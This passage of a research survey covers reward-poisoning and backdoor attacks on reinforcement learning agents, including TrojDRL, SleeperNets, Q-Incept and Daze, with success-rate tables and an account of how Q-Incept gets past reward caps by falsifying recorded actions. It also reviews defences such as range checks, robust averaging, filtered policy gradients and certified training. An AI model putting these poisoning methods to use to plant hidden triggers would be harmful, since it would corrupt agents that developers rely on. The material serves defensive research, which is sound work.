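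In any task, a backdoor of this kind fails if the target action loses the agent more in discounted later rewards than it gains in immediate reward over another action. When rewards must lie between L and U, that immediate gain is at most U − L. The cap therefore protects the agent little against mistakes it can quickly correct, but much more against mistakes that end an episode.

### A simple range check

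Clipping reduces an extreme false reward but leaves the altered record in the training data. Rathbun and colleagues also describe a check that identifies such records. It labels a reward adversarial if it is outside the range of rewards the task can produce.

In the one-decision task, this check catches both TrojDRL and SleeperNets when they use rewards large enough to succeed. It never flags a true reward and doesn't affect the agent's performance. In the Atari game Q*bert, where the agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, these attacks produced false rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

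A range check requires the developer to know the task's true reward range, which may be narrower than the clipping range. CartPole's only ordinary reward is 1, so the check would flag a reward of −0.1, which clipping lets through. The check can't detect a false reward that would be valid elsewhere in the task, such as a 1 in place of a 0. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues argue that other checks could detect tampering, because a reward is a single number and probably deterministic. For example, a developer could recompute the reward from the recorded state and action.

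### Earlier backdoor attacks within the range

Rathbun and colleagues measured the effect of a cap by testing TrojDRL, SleeperNets and a new attack called Q-Incept on PPO agents in seven tasks. Each attack had to keep its rewards between the lowest and highest true rewards seen so far. The researchers set the two older attacks to make very large changes and then clipped the resulting rewards to this range, so that neither attack was weakened by using too little of it.

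Four of the tasks are Atari games. Highway Merge and Safety Car are the driving and robot tasks used to test SleeperNets. In CAGE-2, the agent defends a simulated computer network. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rates at two poisoned fractions, lower fraction first, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Poisoned fraction | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.1% → 0.3% | 15.4% → 22.5% | 20.0% → 55.6% | 100% → 100% |
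| Frogger | 0.1% → 0.3% | 44.0% → 4.4% | 45.9% → 0% | 89.5% → 100% |
| Pac-Man | 0.1% → 0.3% | 48.9% → 13.5% | 42.7% → 11.3% | 60.1% → 100% |
| Breakout | 0.05% → 0.1% | 99.1% → 99.3% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.05% → 0.1% | 53.4% → 54.0% | 84.0% → 87.0% | 100% → 100% |
| CAGE-2 | 0.5% → 1% | 0% → 5.6% | 0% → 0.1% | 30.6% → 93.2% |
| Highway Merge | 7.5% → 10% | 3.3% → 1.2% | 1.5% → 1.5% | 53.0% → 61.6% |

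SleeperNets' success rate fell the most. In Highway Merge, it was 100% without a cap, with at most 0.5% of states poisoned, but only 1.5% with a cap, even with 10% poisoned. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* also reports results for the older attacks in Frogger and Pac-Man. With a reward constant of 5 and a poisoned fraction of 0.3%, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time in both games, and TrojDRL 96% to 99%. Under the cap, all four success rates were 14% or lower.

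The cap made almost no difference in Breakout, where the target action was to do nothing. An agent can often stand still for several steps in that game without losing anything. In Frogger, the target action was to move down, which can end the attempt immediately if done at the wrong time. These results fit the rule that a capped reward can outweigh only a small later loss.

In Frogger and Pac-Man, both older attacks did worse with three times as much poisoning. One possible explanation is that the network learned only a rough association with the trigger from a few poisoned examples, but with more examples it learned whether following or ignoring the trigger was better. When rewards are capped, ignoring it is often better. However, the Pac-Man runs varied widely, so some of the drop there may be due to chance.

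### Whether TrojDRL's rewards count as in range

The papers differ on whether TrojDRL respects reward limits. Kiourti and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1, set the poisoned rewards to +1 or −1, and describe the changes as "in-band". Rathbun and colleagues list TrojDRL among the attacks that ignore reward limits.

By "range", Kiourti and colleagues mean the interval to which the training code clips rewards. Rathbun and colleagues mean the rewards that a particular game produces, and they give the range for standard Atari tasks as 0 to 1. That is right for Q*bert but not for Pong, where the agent loses a point whenever its opponent scores. TrojDRL's original rewards are therefore in range in Pong by either definition. In Q*bert, clipping leaves them unchanged, but a check against the game's own range would flag the −1.

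The capped experiments also use a modified version of TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues set its constant to 100, then capped the rewards to the observed range. In Q*bert, this gives the target action a reward of 1 and any other action a reward of 0, a difference of 1 instead of the original 2.

In the tests for *SleeperNets*, TrojDRL's weak version used its original rewards of +1 and −1 in Q*bert and succeeded 88.2% of the time with at most 0.03% of states poisoned. With rewards of 1 and 0, it succeeded only 22.5% of the time at ten times that fraction. The two experiments weren't identical, but both used PPO and the same target action. Clipping rewards to the usual range of −1 to 1 would not have stopped the original attack, but limiting them to the game's own range probably would have weakened it considerably.

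### Altering recorded actions as well

Q-Incept succeeds within the range because it changes the recorded actions as well as the rewards. The agent's training data then shows the target action leading to good outcomes that another action produced. In the one-decision task, the agent would learn that the target action earns an immediate reward of 1 and then leads to "Prosper". The target action would appear to be worth 100, compared with 99 for the action that really leads there.

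Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this attack, the optimal policy takes the target action whenever the trigger is present and otherwise performs the true task optimally. The practical version has to estimate which actions led to good outcomes, so it has no such guarantee.

Q-Incept depended on the false actions in CAGE-2. When the researchers left them out but kept everything else, the attack's success rate fell from 93.2% to below 5%. The results therefore don't show that capped rewards alone can plant a backdoor in such a task.

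As with the uncapped attacks, the success rate rose sharply over a narrow range of poisoned fractions. In Q*bert, it was 21.1% at a poisoned fraction of 0.01%, 98.3% at 0.03% and 100% at 0.05%. In CAGE-2, it rose from about 30% at a fraction of 0.5% to 93.2% at 1% and 100% at 1.5%. The older attacks never exceeded a 6% success rate in CAGE-2, even at a fraction of 2%. Q-Incept also worked against a DQN agent in Q*bert, succeeding 92.6% of the time at a fraction of 0.5% and 88.5% at 1%.

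When the trigger was absent, agents attacked with Q-Incept generally performed about as well as those attacked with the older methods. Pac-Man was the main exception. At the lower fraction, agents attacked with Q-Incept averaged 457 points, compared with 585 for those attacked with SleeperNets. At the higher fraction, the averages were 583 for Q-Incept and 666 for SleeperNets, though scores varied widely between runs.

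Highway Merge was the hardest task to attack. All its rewards are positive, so a capped attacker can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode at once. Agents also learn the task quickly, so the attacker has little time to estimate which actions are good. When the researchers gave Q-Incept accurate estimates in advance, its success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4% at the same poisoning fraction of 10%. Poor estimates therefore explain much of why the task seemed hard to attack, though Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might be able to construct tasks in ways that make backdoors less effective.

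A cap on rewards cannot stop the simulator attack Daze, because Daze does not read or change any rewards. In 2026, Rathbun and colleagues used it to plant backdoors in agents trained on four Atari games, with success rates of 97.6% to 99.9%.

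## Defences and what they guarantee

Clipping, range checks and large margins limit what an attacker can achieve against an ordinary learning algorithm. Researchers have also designed algorithms for settings where some rewards are false. Each of these algorithms needs some assumption about the attack, because if an attacker could alter every reward in any way, the rewards would carry no information about the task.

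| Defence | Rewards the attacker may alter | Size of each change | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case optimisation | All | Any, but the overall change must be the smallest that works | Small tasks with known transition probabilities |
| Robust Q-learning | A random fraction | Any | Small tasks with a table of values |
| Filtered Policy Gradient | All rewards in a fraction of episodes | Any | Tasks with linear Q-values |
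| Certified training | All rewards in a limited number of stored records or episodes | Any | Stored data, including for deep agents |

### Assuming the attacker changed as little as possible

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who wants the agent to learn a target policy π† and makes the smallest change to the rewards that achieves this. The attacker solves this problem:

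minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π.

R stands for the true rewards and R̂ for the altered ones. A policy's score ρ is its expected return, here under the altered rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ. The attack parameter ε is the lead the attacker wants the target policy to have.

The agent knows the transition probabilities and the altered rewards. Without a defence, it would find the best policy for R̂, which is π†. The defended agent instead considers every set of true rewards that this attacker would have turned into R̂, and solves

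max over π of min over R of ρ(π),

where ρ is now the score under the candidate rewards R. In other words, it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible stops once the target policy leads every alternative by at least ε, so some alternatives end up exactly ε behind it. The agent can use those alternatives to identify where the attacker may have intervened.

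If an attacker in the two-action task wants the agent to play B with a lead of 0.1, the smallest change that works lowers A's reward from 1 to 0.85 and raises B's from 0.8 to 0.95. An agent that knows the lead can infer that the true rewards were 0.85 + x for A and 0.95 − x for B, where x is zero or more. If it plays A less than half the time, its average reward could be arbitrarily low, because x could be arbitrarily large. If it plays A at least half the time, the worst case is x = 0, where B has the higher reward, so it should play B as often as that limit allows. The agent therefore gets the best worst-case result by playing each action half the time, which earns an average of 0.90 per step whatever x is. With the actual rewards, always playing B would earn 0.80 and always playing A would earn 1.

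In larger tasks, the agent can find the defence policy by solving a linear program. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones, so a developer can calculate a minimum score without knowing the true rewards. They also give a condition under which the defence limits the damage relative to the target policy. Where that condition fails, the defence could do arbitrarily worse than optimising the poisoned rewards, depending on the true rewards.

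The agent usually has to guess an upper limit for ε. If the guess is high enough, the agent finds the same policy as if it had known ε, because it can read ε from the smallest lead in the poisoned rewards. If the guess is too low, the agent concludes that nobody attacked and learns the target policy. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a larger lead, but this requires larger changes to the rewards. In the two-action task, a lead of 0.5 requires changing each reward by 0.35 instead of 0.15.

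A high guess lowers the agent's reward when the data is clean. If the true rewards were 0.85 and 0.95, the agent would still divide its time between the two actions and average 0.90 instead of 0.95.

The researchers tested the defence on a navigation task with nine states and a grid with 18. The best policy had a true score of 0.45 in the navigation task and −0.70 in the grid, while the target policy scored −0.26 and −1.75. The defence scored well above the target policy in both tasks as long as the guess for ε was high enough. Random noise added after the attack weakened the defence because it blurred the exact leads the agent looks for. A more tolerant search helped when the rewards were noisy but could lower the score when they were not.

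### Replacing the raw reward with a robust average

Another approach assumes nothing about the attacker's goal, but requires most of the rewards for each action to be unaltered. The agent can then use an average that extreme values barely affect, such as a trimmed average, which discards equal numbers of the lowest and highest rewards and averages the rest. Suppose 20 plays of an action would have earned rewards of 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, which average 10.5, and an attacker replaces one, two or four of the middle values with a large negative number. The trimmed average discards that many rewards from each end.

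| Rewards altered | Ordinary average, false rewards of −100 | Ordinary average, false rewards of −100,000 | Trimmed average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 5.0 | −4,990 | 10.0 |
| 2 of 20 | −0.6 | −9,991 | 9.4 |
| 4 of 20 | −11.6 | −19,992 | 7.8 |

Once a false reward is lower than all the true ones, making it more extreme doesn't change the trimmed average. Some error remains because trimming removes high true rewards along with the false ones, so the error grows with the fraction of rewards the attacker altered.

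In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) build this idea into an algorithm called Robust Async-Q. It stores every reward received for each state-action pair. It uses half of these rewards to set a lower and an upper cut-off, then averages the rewards in the other half that fall between the cut-offs. The Q-learning update uses this average instead of the raw reward. The trimmed average can still occasionally be far off, so the algorithm replaces it with zero if it exceeds a threshold that tightens as data accumulates. A variant uses a growing threshold, so the developer doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards.

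In their model, each reward has the same probability p of being false, and a false reward can take any value. With high probability, the largest error in any Q-value after T steps is at most about

C₁ / √T + C₂σ√p / (λ(1 − γ)).

Here σ reflects the size and spread of the true rewards, and λ is the share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair. C₁ depends on the task and, weakly, on T, while C₂ is a constant. The first term is similar to the error of ordinary Q-learning without an attack. The second term doesn't shrink with more data or grow with the size of the perturbations.

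No algorithm can avoid an error proportional to √p when rewards are noisy. Suppose an action always earns 0 in one task, while in another it earns 10 on 1% of plays and 0 otherwise. An attacker who controls 1% of the rewards in the first task can set them to 10. The two tasks then look identical, so the agent can't tell whether the action is worth 0 or 0.1 per play, however long it trains. Maity and Mitra use such a pair of tasks to prove that, for any algorithm, the error in the Q-values can be as large as a constant times σ√p / (1 − γ).

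The ambiguity disappears if an action in a given state always earns the same reward, as in the five-square game. The agent can then take the median of the rewards it has received for that action in that state, which equals the true reward as long as more than half of them are uncorrupted.

The upper bound exceeds this unavoidable error by a factor that grows as λ shrinks. In a task with 100 states and 40 actions, λ is at most 1/4,000, so dividing by it makes the bound at least 4,000 times as large. Maity and Mitra (2026) remove this factor in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*. Their algorithm, BR-Async-Q, leaves the Q-table unchanged while it collects a batch of experience. It then computes robust averages for all the state-action pairs and updates the whole table once. Each update is less noisy because it uses many visits. The error from false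 rewards is then proportional to σ√p / (1 − γ), which matches the lower bound. The method also tolerates a fraction of false next states.

Both guarantees assume that the attacker chooses the false rewards but not the steps on which they appear. In many of the attacks in earlier sections, the attacker chooses the steps too. In the two-action task, an agent that prefers A and explores on 10% of steps plays B on 5% of them. An attacker who can alter 5% of all steps could therefore replace every reward for B, leaving the agent no true rewards from which any average could estimate B's value.

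The guarantees also require a table of values and a fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every state. The developer needs an upper limit on p, and BR-Async-Q's cut-off formulas work only if p is below about 8%.

With no attack and p set to zero, the error bounds are about as good as those for ordinary Q-learning. If the developer sets p higher as a precaution, trimming can discard rare but genuine rewards. An action that earns 100 on 1% of plays and nothing otherwise is worth 1 per play on average, but dropping the top 5% of rewards will usually reduce its estimated value to 0.

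### Tests with enormous false rewards

Maity and Mitra tested Robust Async-Q on a task with 50 states, 20 actions and average rewards between 0 and 20. The attacker subtracted 100,000 from up to 1% of the rewards. Ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while Robust Async-Q's estimates settled near the true Q-values. BR-Async-Q's estimates also settled near the true values in tests with false rewards as low as −100 million.

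The researchers also tested Robust Async-Q on FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with holes in the ice and normally earns 1 for reaching the goal. They added noise to the rewards, and an attacker had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of replacing the goal reward with a number between −10 and −1 billion. Training lasted 90,000 episodes. Judged by how well the learned policy would do under the true rewards, Robust Async-Q stayed closer to the best policy than ordinary Q-learning did.

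In CliffWalking, the agent normally loses 100 points for stepping off a cliff. The attacker sometimes turned this penalty into a reward of up to 100,000. The robust version again scored better in the unaltered task.

These attacks targeted particular events but left about 70% or more of the rewards for each event unaltered, so a robust average could still work. The tests don't cover an attacker who alters almost every reward for one rarely chosen action.

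### Robust policy gradients

Deep agents can't keep a separate average for every state and action. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead filters the data that a policy-gradient method learns from. The attacker it considers knows the algorithm, sees each action before responding, and can alter every reward and next state in a fraction p of episodes.

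They begin with natural policy gradient, which fits a linear regression to the returns that followed each action and then raises the probability of actions with higher fitted values. Their algorithm, Filtered Policy Gradient, makes this regression robust in four steps:

1. Fit the regression to all the data.
2. Measure how strongly each record pulls on the fitted weights, and find the direction in which these pulls vary most.
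3. If the variation is suspiciously large, discard records with extreme pulls in that direction.
4. Fit the regression again, and repeat until the variation looks normal.

The table shows how the theoretical loss of return depends on p. The actual bounds multiply these factors by constants that depend on the task.

| Situation | Loss grows with | Factor at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss for any algorithm, in the worst case | p | 0.01 |
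| Natural policy gradient, false rewards between 0 and 1 | √p | 0.10 |
| Filtered Policy Gradient, false rewards of any size | p to the power 1/4 | 0.32 |

The middle row shows that when rewards are capped, even an ordinary algorithm has some protection. However, the constants can be very large. The full bound for that row is proportional to

W√(|A|κp / (1 − γ)³),

where |A| is the number of actions and W is a limit on the size of the regression weights. κ measures how well the states where training starts cover those that the best policy visits, and is about 1 in the best case. No Q-value can exceed W. At γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, with two actions and κ at 1, the formula gives 141W, so the bound is useless unless its hidden constant is tiny. The theory also assumes linear Q-values and a short list of actions.

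The experiments are more encouraging. The researchers added the filter to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, and tested it on six simulated robot tasks with three runs each. In 1% of episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of every reward and multiplied it by a number between 1 and 64, choosing the most harmful number for each algorithm. Under this attack, ordinary TRPO failed completely in every task. TRPO with the filter, whether attacked or not, performed about as well as ordinary TRPO did without an attack. The filter requires a lot of memory and computation when the network is large.

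In Humanoid, the hardest task, ordinary TRPO learned normally when the attacker multiplied the reversed rewards by 1, 2 or 4. Larger multipliers did more harm to ordinary TRPO, but they also made the false data easier to detect, and the filter removed more of it.

### Weak attacks and false security

Xu and colleagues object that reversing rewards is a weak attack and that testing a defence against weak attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Their evidence is the Hopper test described earlier, in which action evasion did far more damage than sign reversal when each was applied to 1% of steps.

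Their comparison doesn't settle how strong the earlier test was. They reversed rewards without enlarging them, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues multiplied rewards by up to 64. That attack ruined ordinary TRPO, which has no defence against poisoning, but it may still be easy to filter out.

Action evasion could also bypass the limit on the fraction of poisoned episodes. A Hopper episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so an attacker who alters 1% of steps can put about ten false rewards in every full-length episode. Nearly all episodes are then poisoned, and the guarantee for Filtered Policy Gradient no longer helps. Xu and colleagues attacked undefended agents, so their results don't show how well the filter would work in practice.

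Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, protect a SAC agent that controls a simulated radio network by clipping its rewards and filtering out statistical outliers. They report that this defence maintained the network's performance under attack. They designed it to run in real time, and say that defences with theoretical guarantees are often computationally intensive. But like the range check, a filter for unusual rewards can miss poisoned rewards that look normal.

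### Certified training on stored data

A certified defence calculates a limit on the harm that any attack within a given budget could do, so its guarantee does not depend on how strong the test attacks were. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for deep reinforcement learning agents that learn from stored data. It covers attacks that add, delete or rewrite up to r records, or up to r whole episodes, and that can change the states and actions as well as the rewards.

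The method adds random noise to the network's updates during training. It borrows this technique from differential privacy, which protects the people in a data set by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. The same limit restricts an attacker. In one version of the guarantee,

J′ ≥ e⁻ᵏ(J − bq),

where J is the expected return after training on clean data, J′ is the expected return after training on poisoned data, and b is the largest possible return. The numbers k and q measure how much r changes could alter the probability of any training outcome. If k is 0.69 and q is negligible, for example, no attack within the budget can reduce the expected return by more than half.

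The researchers trained 50 agents on each data set and estimated J from 500 games. They also certified individual actions by letting the agents vote. If the winning action leads by enough votes, r changes to the data can't alter the result. The table shows results for DQN agents in two Atari games. The last column gives the number of stored episodes an attacker could alter without changing the chosen action, averaged over the states tested.

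| Game | Noise level | Score on clean data | Altered episodes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 20.1 | No guarantee |
| Freeway | 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | 0 | 385.4 | No guarantee |
| Breakout | 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a lower score. On clean data, the score fell by between 16% and 20% in Freeway and between 5% and 30% in Breakout. The drop also depended on the algorithm. C51, a relative of DQN, lost 74% of its Breakout score at the highest noise level, and implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm, lost up to 14% in HalfCheetah.

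The method guaranteed at least half the expected return with up to 7.17% of the stored episodes poisoned in Freeway (about 70 of 976) and up to 2.05% in Breakout. Liu and colleagues compare these figures with 0.008% and 0.0075% for COPA, an earlier method that works only in deterministic tasks. The COPA figures are probably fractions mislabelled as percentages, and should read 0.8% and 0.75%, because 0.008% of 976 episodes is less than one episode. The improvement would then be about ninefold in Freeway and threefold in Breakout.

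The guarantees are much weaker when the attacker can pick individual records. At the highest noise level in Breakout, on average, the agents' chosen action was safe against changes to 17.7 of the 2 million stored records, or about 0.0009%. BadRL poisoned 0.003% of training steps to plant its backdoor in Breakout, but it did so during live training, which these certificates don't cover.
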